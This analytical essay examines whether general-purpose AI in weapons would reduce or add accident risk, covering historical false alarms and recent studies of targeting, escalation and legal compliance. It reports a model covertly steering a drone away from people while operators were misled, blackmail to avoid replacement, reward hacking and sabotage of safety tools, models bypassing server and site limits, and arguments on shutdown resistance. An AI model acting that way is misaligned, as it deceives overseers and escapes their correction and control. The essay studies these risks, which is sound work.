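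Testing a model on Petrov's case proves little, because the story is famous and its outcome is probably in the model's training data. A better test would mix unpublished false alarms with simulated attacks. The attacks are needed to catch a model that labels every warning a false alarm, which would pass a test based on Petrov's case alone.

Background knowledge can also be false. Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing blood bank stocks and political leaders' movements. KGB agents earned credit for sending reports, so they supplied worthless data. An AGI might have suspected the reports were unreliable, but it could not have replaced them with accurate ones.

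### Iran Air 655

The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes also exercised human judgement, but they still shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the captain decided to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

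The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the errors from the ship's recordings. An operator left his identification equipment focused on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. He picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots, and the ship's Aegis combat system displayed this correctly, but another sailor then began calling out that it was descending towards the ship. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the false reports without checking his own screen.

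Navy medical specialists who studied the crew suggested that stress had contributed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit a story they already believe. The crew had reasons to believe the aircraft was hostile. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

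Petrov and the Vincennes crew both interpreted an uncertain signal using what they knew about the world, and their expectations led Petrov to doubt a false alarm and the crew to believe one. An AGI given the crew's intelligence briefings might have formed the same expectation they did. It would also have had the same rules of engagement, under which commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. If the ship's survival is valued highly enough, firing at an aircraft that is probably harmless is the best choice under the formula.

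Still, a machine that read its own data correctly would have avoided one of the worst errors. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's combat system. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He thought the altitude alone would probably not have settled the matter when so much else was uncertain and there was so little time.

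The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions and previous experience. Two captains therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft within minutes of each other, and a human-level AGI might have agreed with either of them.

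After the investigation, the Navy planned narrower remedies. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change how Aegis displayed critical information and to give its operators psychological tests. Crowe also wanted the Navy to consider showing on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Which cases needed general intelligence

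| Case | Simpler remedy | What AGI might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Tighter missile criteria, the missing codes, a direct link to headquarters | Doubting the classification and asking the neighbouring battery |
| F-18, 2003 | Separate commands to prepare and to fire | Asking what the officer meant |
| F-22s at the date line | Simulating the crossing before the flight | Following the tanker, if the AGI was still running |
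| Petrov, 1983 | Waiting for radar confirmation | Seeing that a five-missile attack made no sense |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Displaying whether an aircraft is climbing or descending | Checking every report against the ship's data, without stress |

Petrov's case depended most on general understanding, because he combined facts about technology, strategy and the consequences of a mistake. In the other four, a modest change to equipment or procedure would probably have been enough, such as a few lines of code to check a spoken report against a recorded altitude.

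But the table makes simpler remedies look better than they are, because once investigators know what went wrong, they can usually name a simple way to prevent it. Scharre makes this point about disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, which people could have prevented if they had foreseen that particular combination of failures. A new display on the Vincennes would not have helped the Patriot crews fifteen years later. General intelligence is valuable if it can also prevent accidents for which nobody has yet written a rule.

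Nobody can measure that benefit from a handful of famous cases. They are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and people rarely investigate the many occasions when ordinary rules worked. A proper estimate would need a random sample of encounters, including those in which holding fire would have been a mistake.

### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers shoot too soon because they are afraid, and some take revenge for dead friends. A machine has no fear or anger, and because it doesn't need to protect its own life, it can wait until it is more certain of its target. In Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre described a related argument that armies should use such weapons if they could one day avoid mistakes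 that people make, as self-driving cars might.

The shooting down of Iran Air 655 supports part of Arkin's case. The frightened crew misread the airliner's altitude, while their Aegis combat system recorded it correctly. But Aegis was a narrow system, and narrow weapons already lack fear and anger. Arkin's argument is therefore a reason to automate, but it favors AGI only if the task also requires understanding the situation. AGI might even lose some of the advantage, because a system that learned from human writing could pick up human habits of reasoning, such as interpreting ambiguous evidence to fit what one already believes.

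The argument from self-preservation is stronger for some weapons than for others. An army can accept losing a cheap drone that waits too long to fire, but a Patriot battery protects ground troops, so waiting puts them at risk even if nobody is inside the battery.

Emotions can also restrain people. Petrov understood what a nuclear war would mean, and Scharre's team did not consider shooting the girl. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that weighing the value of an enemy's life prevents some of the worst violence in war, a view Scharre describes without fully endorsing. An AGI might know everything a person knows about killing without being reluctant to kill. But a designer could give a machine a strict rule against firing in doubtful cases, which it could follow without having feelings.

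Another reply is that even if a weapon is safer than soldiers when armies follow all the instructions, it may not be safer when they ignore them. Scharre cites landmines, which armies could use lawfully if they marked and recorded the minefields, but in practice many countries scattered mines from the air. General intelligence might help, since the weapon could notice that it was somewhere it should not be. But it could refuse to attack only if the army had left it free to do so.

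### Narrow machines with too much credit

In 2017, the computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that the pressing danger comes from machines that are less intelligent than people assume. He dismissed fears of superhuman AI as remote and warned against giving narrow systems responsibilities they couldn't handle. A Go program that beat the world's best players could not even move the pieces on a real board, but people expect it to be clever in other ways because a human who played that well would be. Bundy argued that such misplaced confidence could even threaten humanity if, for instance, someone let an unintelligent machine control weapons of mass destruction.

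Bundy thought the world had come close to this with the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan of 1983 to destroy Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to respond within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the attack. He and other computer scientists argued that it would most likely respond to a false alarm and start the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but people had been there to stop any retaliation.

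If Bundy is right about the cause of such accidents, real general intelligence should reduce them, because it would remove the gap between what the machine understands and what people expect of it. His scepticism about progress is less convincing now, since each system he discussed did one kind of task and general-purpose models do many. But people can make the error he described with these models too. A model that can explain the law of war fluently may still misjudge a man with a shovel, and its fluency gives officers more reason to trust it than they had to trust a Go program.

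Bundy proposed a more modest remedy than general intelligence. He wanted AI systems to contain a model of their own limits, so that they could recognise when they were outside their competence and warn their users. A narrow weapon with this ability could hold fire in strange situations without understanding them. It would be easier to build than an AGI and would not need broad goals of its own. However, it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot's software identified the aircraft as an ordinary missile.

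Bundy also predicted that the areas in which AI fails would shrink but not disappear. For a weapon, that would mean fewer wrongful attacks, but the remaining weaknesses would be harder to find. A soldier who works with a crude drone soon learns that it confuses tractors with tanks. If a much better weapon makes a comparable mistake once in ten thousand encounters, its operators may not see it until it causes an accident.

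## How well today's general-purpose models judge threats and targets

Today's general-purpose models can explain what an ambulance is for and why soldiers may not shoot someone who is surrendering. Studies from 2025 and 2026 examined whether the models apply this knowledge when asked to find targets, assess a threat or plan an attack.

### Targets in drone and satellite images

The most direct test is *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera views, similar to those from kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and asked frontier models to mark targets. The models usually complied,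 and they often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or could no longer fight.

In a second test, the models marked military targets in real satellite images of Minab, an Iranian city where a primary school sits next to a military complex. The United States bombed the school in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. A wall had separated the school from the complex for years, and one of the images showed children in a playground, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report on the study.

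The third test was a drone survey of about 30 rounds, in which the models only had to report whether they could see people. Each time a model reported a person, the next image showed the same place after an air strike, with craters, burnt ground and people lying still.

Albeu gives results for several of the 14 models. These are the rates for ordinary requests:

| Model | Marked at least one target in drone images | Marked the Minab school | Drone survey |
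|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% | 34% | Continued to the end |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% | Continued to the end |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 69% | Stopped at round 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 0% | Stopped at round 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 0% | Stopped at round 7 |

The drone-image figures count every test in which a model marked anything, and many of the marks may have been on tanks or armed soldiers, so the figures are not error rates. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many protected people the images contained, how many of them the model marked, and how many genuine targets it missed. Vals AI says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon.

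The Minab figures are closer to error rates, since the school was a civilian building. According to a Russian report, CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), OpenAI's models mostly refused the drone requests or returned empty lists, so their zeros do not show that they recognised a school. When they did take part, they marked the school 28% to 41% of the time, similar to the Chinese models.

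The American forces that bombed the school had far more information than a satellite image. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. A more intelligent machine could have prevented the strike only if it had received the note. It might have read everything it received more thoroughly than a busy officer, but that advantage comes as much from not tiring and having access to records as from general intelligence.

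Other limits make it hard to apply the results to weapons. Most of the drone images were synthetic, and Jaff and Ozerov tested commercial models, which may behave differently from versions supplied to armed forces. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* explains that large models also respond slowly and need more computing power than most drones carry, which makes real-time targeting difficult. The researchers thought it more likely in the near term that someone would use the models to label large amounts of combat video, then train small targeting systems on the labels. A system trained this way could learn to mark ambulances as targets, as a general-purpose model does, but without that model's ability to explain what an ambulance is.

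### The false report about a Chinese ship

A general-purpose model has already contributed to a military near miss, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

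An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again, this time to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent out the report. Commanders were used to trusting such reports.

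The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air, according to Republic World's *AI-Generated False Intelligence Nearly Triggered US-China Military Confrontation*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding. One source told CNN the mistake "almost started a war".

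This was an intelligence error, not a weapon failure. No machine selected a target, and people made every decision to act. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, so the case is weak evidence about the abilities of the best models. The case also can't provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many correct reports analysts produced in the same way. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. The sources also said that the American armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets.

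The case is still relevant to accident risk because of how the error spread. General-purpose models can make more elaborate and persuasive mistakes than narrow systems. A narrow classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank produces a label and a score, while the chatbot produced a conclusion about nuclear proliferation backed by classified sources. A second use of AI removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious. Officials caught the error because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare. An autonomous weapon that reached a similar conclusion could act on it before anyone asked where it came from.

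The chatbot may not have been a specialised military system either. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If that is right, tests of commercial models are more informative about military ones than they might seem.

### Models in wargames

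Researchers have also asked language models to play national leaders in a crisis. These experiments test how a model responds to an ambiguous threat when overreacting could start or widen a war, although they involve strategy rather than picking targets.

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. They gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of invented countries in simulations that involved invasions and cyber-attacks. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

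Those models are long out of date, and later studies give conflicting impressions of their successors. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made one-off decisions in geopolitical scenarios, choosing whether to negotiate, match the opponent's move or escalate. They took more risks when the scenario described a possible loss than when it described a possible gain, as people often do. But in the three scenarios written in English, they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions.

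Six months later, Kenneth Payne of King's College London obtained nearly the opposite result in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against each other. They played 21 games over 329 turns, according to PJ Media's *Three Top AI Models in Simulated War Games Recommended Using Nukes* (2026). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. Some news coverage presented that figure as the share of games in which the models recommended using nuclear weapons. Payne did find that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in three quarters of them, according to NukeWatch's *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*.

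The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country was making the decision, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

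GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the CSIS study, so their results probably differ largely because of how the experiments were designed. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions, as Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, independently of all other decisions, about 48% of games would include nuclear use. The scenarios and the players' reactions to each other presumably explain the rest of the gap between that figure and "almost all". Jensen and colleagues note that in Payne's games a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield.

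These studies do not show whether newer models escalate less than older ones, because the scenarios, available choices and game lengths changed along with the models. They suggest that a low rate of escalation in single decisions would not be enough to make a weapon safe. A weapon on a long patrol near an adversary's forces makes many decisions, and the adversary responds to them.

The models in the CSIS study were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the answers had changed. The researchers had used a setting that adds randomness to what a model writes. A weapon's designers could turn this off, but the weapon would then give the same answer every time it received exactly the same input, even if that answer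 was wrong.

The CSIS scenarios also left out some of the most sensible responses, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or sending a private message. Asking a neighbouring battery about the aircraft might have saved the Tornado in 2003. When the researchers let the models reject all the options in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers, though most of their alternatives were close to one of the original choices. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether officers would have been more restrained. However, Jensen and colleagues cite Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China wargame.

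### Knowing the laws of war

Models do better when they answer questions about the law in writing. In December 2025, soon after the Pentagon introduced a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini, someone asked it about a commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors of a strike on a suspected drug boat. The chatbot replied that the order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* reports that a military source got a similar answer to a similar question. The answer was right, but the case was easy, since killing shipwrecked people is a textbook example of an illegal order. The user had also described the facts and asked whether they broke the rules, whereas a weapon would have to notice the survivors and raise the legal question itself.

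Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to this. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields, or a military objective next to a protected building. Military lawyers had drawn up checklists for what counted as a violation. The models' compliance scores measure how often they recommended something lawful when a legal constraint applied:

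- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%.
- Three large open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 76% and 82%.
- Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31% and 39%.

Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to notice that a legal constraint applied, since models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also complied more often. The small models often recommended striking hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. The larger models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether the expected harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain. Letting models reason at length before answering also reduced violations. Greater understanding therefore seems to prevent this kind of error, as the optimistic argument about AGI predicts.

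The results are less encouraging for a weapon that has to carry its own computer. The small models took about 30 seconds to reach a decision on a gaming laptop, while the air crew who steered their weapon away from a church in Serbia had twelve seconds after the picture became clear. Compressing the models to save memory made them faster, but most decisions still took longer than five seconds, and compliance fell sharply, from 31% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

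Even at the best score, 8% of the relevant decisions were unlawful. Nobody gave the same scenarios to human officers, so the study doesn't show whether they would do better or worse than 92%. Three of the tested AI models also served as judges, and although the lawyers' checklists limited their discretion, some bias is possible. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models.

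*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions from American military law and doctrine and found substantial variation in how well they followed the rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues to measure legal and moral harm. Every model it tested attacked civilian objects in simulated conflicts, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

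Anthropic's models did best in the written test by Li and colleagues, but a successor, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the school in Minab more often than any other model. The written scenarios stated the important facts, while the satellite images required the model to work out what a building was, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have failed to recognise the school. Alternatively, it may have recognised the school and marked it anyway because it was asked for targets. The marks do not show which happened, and a designer would have to fix the two problems differently.

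### Expertise and false alarms

Some of the best evidence for the models' abilities comes from the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. In 2026 it put four commercial models through its oral comprehensive examination, and no member of the panels, which included military and civilian faculty, failed any of them. The examination tests whether a candidate can discuss strategy at a senior level, so a model that passes has at least the vocabulary and concepts of an experienced officer. But candidates don't have to work with poor images or broken radios, and wrong answers don't put lives at risk.

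Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. For example, the company tested whether models could use fragments of information to locate people. This is an important part of targeting, but it is a different skill from judging whether attacking someone would be a mistake.

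Evidence about false alarms is scarcer. No published study has tested current models on a realistic mix of false alarms and real attacks in a military warning centre. The nearest substitute comes from weather forecasting. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) used 117 cases built from real American weather alerts to test an emergency-preparedness assistant that ran on Claude. An alert was active in 69 of the cases, and there was none in 32.

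When the model had access to the official alerts, its answers never described conditions as calm during an active warning. But under neutral instructions, they raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases without an alert. With the same weather information, the developers' own instructions reduced this rate to zero, and a single sentence accounted for part of the difference.

It is encouraging that the assistant made neither kind of error when given the right instructions, but the sample was small. With no false alarms in 32 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%, far too high for a weapon that meets thousands of harmless objects. The experiment also suggests that a general-purpose model's threshold for raising an alarm depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. Petrov's caution came from what he knew about the satellites and nuclear strategy, and one sentence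 in his orders seems unlikely to have changed it so much.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2026 that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Transformer, which quotes him, points out that the self-driving car company Waymo needed years of driving data and careful testing before its cars worked in a limited number of mapped areas, and that general-purpose models have had no similar preparation for combat. Amodei knows these models well, and he was arguing against the commercial interest of his own company, which could have sold them for this purpose. But he was judging the models of that time, and he offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable.

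### Which of these weaknesses AGI would share

An AGI would by definition be about as good as a trained analyst at recognising a school in a satellite image, and about as good as an officer at noticing when a legal constraint applies. The difference between small and large models in the test by Li and colleagues suggests that more capable models make fewer such mistakes. Today's error rates should therefore not be used to forecast how an AGI would perform.

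An AGI that only matched human judgment could still make the mistakes people make. Human planners chose the school in Minab as a target, and an analyst and several commanders believed the report about the Chinese ship. An AGI might also be too large to run on a weapon. If the first ones need a data centre, an army would have to choose between a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a smaller onboard model that falls short of human ability.

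A machine can understand a situation and still carry out a harmful task. During the drone survey, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground and that it "must not overthink safety", then sent the same report as before. The report correctly stated that people were visible, so better vision would not have stopped the model from sending it.

Among Anthropic's models, willingness to select targets increased with ability. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, selected targets in 6% of the satellite tests, while the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to Albeu. Vals AI attributes the change to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the principles it trains Claude on, which removed a general instruction to be peaceful. Nobody has tested this explanation by training two models that differ only in those principles. If it is right, willingness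 depends mainly on how developers choose to train a model, and they could make an AGI as willing or unwilling as they wanted.

This matters for accidents as well as for misuse. If an officer mistakes a school for a barracks and orders a strike, a weapon with general intelligence might notice the playground, but it would prevent the accident only by questioning the order or holding fire. The optimistic case therefore depends on a machine that objects to mistaken orders and carries out sound ones. An army would not accept the blanket refusals of OpenAI's models in a weapon and would presumably remove them through training. In any case, Li and colleagues found that refusals are a poor guide to judgement. The leading commercial models all refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. The models that refused most often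 were also not the ones that best complied with the law.

In a version of the drone survey's test that let models choose where the drone went next, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon inferred after a few rounds what was happening to the people it reported. According to Albeu, it then deliberately steered the drone to empty locations instead of openly refusing. Its reports would have caused no further deaths, but the operators would have believed that the drone was still searching for people when it was avoiding them.

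## A weapon that understands its orders but pursues other goals

Gemini 4 Carbon disobeyed in a way that spared people. A weapon could equally disobey by attacking people its commander wanted to spare, because it can know what the commander wants without pursuing it. A fraudster, similarly, may understand exactly what an auditor is looking for without sharing the auditor's goals.

A goal here is a result that a system steers towards, changing its plan when something gets in the way. Having such a goal need not involve feelings. Misalignment is the main reason to think AGI could bring more serious dangers than narrow software, since a misaligned weapon would apply its general intelligence to the wrong goal.

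### How training can produce the wrong goal

Engineers train a modern AI model by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by writing goals into it directly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes two ways this training can fail. The score may not match what the designers want, so the model learns to pursue the score instead. Or the score may be right, but the model learns a different goal that earned the same scores in training, and the difference appears only in new conditions.

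Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of a flawed score. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers, which are common in honest answers but do not make an answer honest.

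Anthropic then tested how such flaws affect a model by deliberately training one on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve it. In simulations, it attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This is fairly good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change, although another AI model simulated all of the tested model's effects on the outside world.

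An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, also found that cheating can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either.

Flawed training tasks are common even at a company that looks for them. In a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The simulated battles an army used to train a weapon would probably contain similar flaws, and a more intelligent weapon would be better at finding them.

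### A drone rewarded for destroying missile sites

In 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a story about a drone that learned to attack its operator. According to PolitiFact's summary, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving final approval. Its training had reinforced destroying the sites, so it killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After further training against killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

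None of this happened. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains. According to IEEE Spectrum, he still maintained that the outcome was plausible enough to foresee without running the experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how a real drone would behave, but a few invented numbers can illustrate why the scoring would be a problem.

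Suppose the drone earns ten points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator refuses permission for three. Obeying earns 70 points, while silencing the operator and destroying every site earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that total to 50, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower to cut the operator off. The designers can add a penalty for that too, but they then have to anticipate the next workaround.

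They could instead give the drone ten points for every refusal it obeys. It would then earn 100 points by behaving well and gain nothing from cutting off the operator. But it could also earn points by proposing targets it expected the operator to refuse, such as hospitals. An operator who had to reject a stream of hospitals would have less attention for the real decisions.

A narrow drone can also learn to exploit a flawed scoring system, so this problem is not unique to AGI. But a narrow drone would have to discover the connection between the tower and the refusals by chance during training, while a general intelligence could infer it from what it already knows about radio towers.

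The danger also differs from ordinary misclassification. If a narrow weapon attacks a friendly missile battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, a better camera or a working identification signal might prevent the error, and the weapon does nothing to stop its operators from correcting it. Now suppose an AGI weapon was trained on ranges where every missile battery belonged to the enemy. The goals "destroy enemy batteries" and "destroy batteries" would have earned identical scores there. If the weapon learned the second goal, it could recognise a friendly battery perfectly and attack it anyway, and better sensors would make the attack more accurate rather than prevent it.

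### Bostrom's argument about shutdown and resources

Hamilton's imaginary drone attacked its operator because the operator was in its way. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the general argument, now known as instrumental convergence, that some things are useful for almost any goal, including staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to seek them even if it had no hostility to people.

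Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend a version of the argument and discuss two objections. In one, Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people. They also distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. More power nearly always helps with an open-ended goal, but extreme power is of little use for a closed-ended one.

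The other objection is that an AGI might have competing habits and no single goal that it consistently maximises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that anything worth calling AGI could plan, and that a system that plans would notice that power is useful. But they accept that systems with closed-ended goals or habit-driven behaviour may be less likely to take extreme measures.

They discuss AI that surpasses people at virtually everything and could dominate humanity. A human-level weapon is much more limited, and one half of Bostrom's argument applies to it more strongly than the other.

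The argument about resources is weak for a drone with half an hour of fuel, one warhead and the goal of destroying a particular radar tonight, because money or extra computers would arrive too late to help. The argument is stronger for a weapon that patrols for months, or for software that directs many weapons and keeps running between missions. It is strongest if the software's goal is something like winning the war, which has no obvious stopping point.

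Avoiding shutdown, by contrast, can be useful even on a short mission. A recall order would prevent the strike, and the weapon may be able to resist it just by ignoring a radio message. A soldier who ignored the order would risk a court martial, but nobody can punish a drone after it destroys itself in the attack, so its designers can discourage disobedience only through training beforehand.

But Bostrom's argument applies only to weapons whose goals leave out obedience. A drone whose goal was to destroy the radar unless recalled would gain nothing by ignoring a recall. By the same argument, though, a small error in training could lead the drone to resist shutdown, for example if it learned to destroy the radar but not to stop when recalled.

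Experiments have produced something like this behaviour. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a test from May 2025 in which the model learned from emails that a newer one might replace it. The model threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement in 84% of runs, even when told that the new model would have similar values.

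The cause may have been different from the one Bostrom described. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-interested. The company says newer models no longer do it. If the model was imitating stories, developers can remove the behaviour by changing what it learns from, whereas a system that had reasoned that survival was useful might reach the same conclusion again. Related problems have persisted in other tests, though, and Anthropic's later case studies discuss models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

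### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein extends the argument from one disobedient machine to a war. He considers AGI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate others' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. Conflicting goals alone would not lead to war, because fighting destroys things that both sides could otherwise share.

He borrows a standard model from political science to show when bargaining fails. Suppose two sides are contesting a pot worth 1, and war would destroy 20% of it. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and no deal can give both of them that much.

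Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be especially likely between people and AI, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have no record of earlier wars to learn from. Even if both sides agreed on the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a bargain while AI was becoming more powerful. In one of his examples, AI systems that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, so a compromise would be difficult.

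A single drone could not fight such a war. Goldstein is describing AI systems that together could compete with a state, though he argues that they would not need a government and could be a swarm of identical agents. An army that adopted AGI weapons would have given such systems some of the means they need to fight.

The paper explains how a conflict could turn violent once AI systems have opposing goals and enough power. It is much less useful for estimating how likely a weapon is to have such goals, and the behaviour of existing models is more informative about that.

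### What Claude models did on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

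Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the server and used it to complete the calculation. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

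Weapons often receive impossible tasks, because the target has moved or the only route to it crosses an area where the weapon is not allowed to fire. A weapon with the same tendency might treat that restriction as an obstacle to get around. Too much commitment to the mission could cause this even if the weapon had no ambition of its own.

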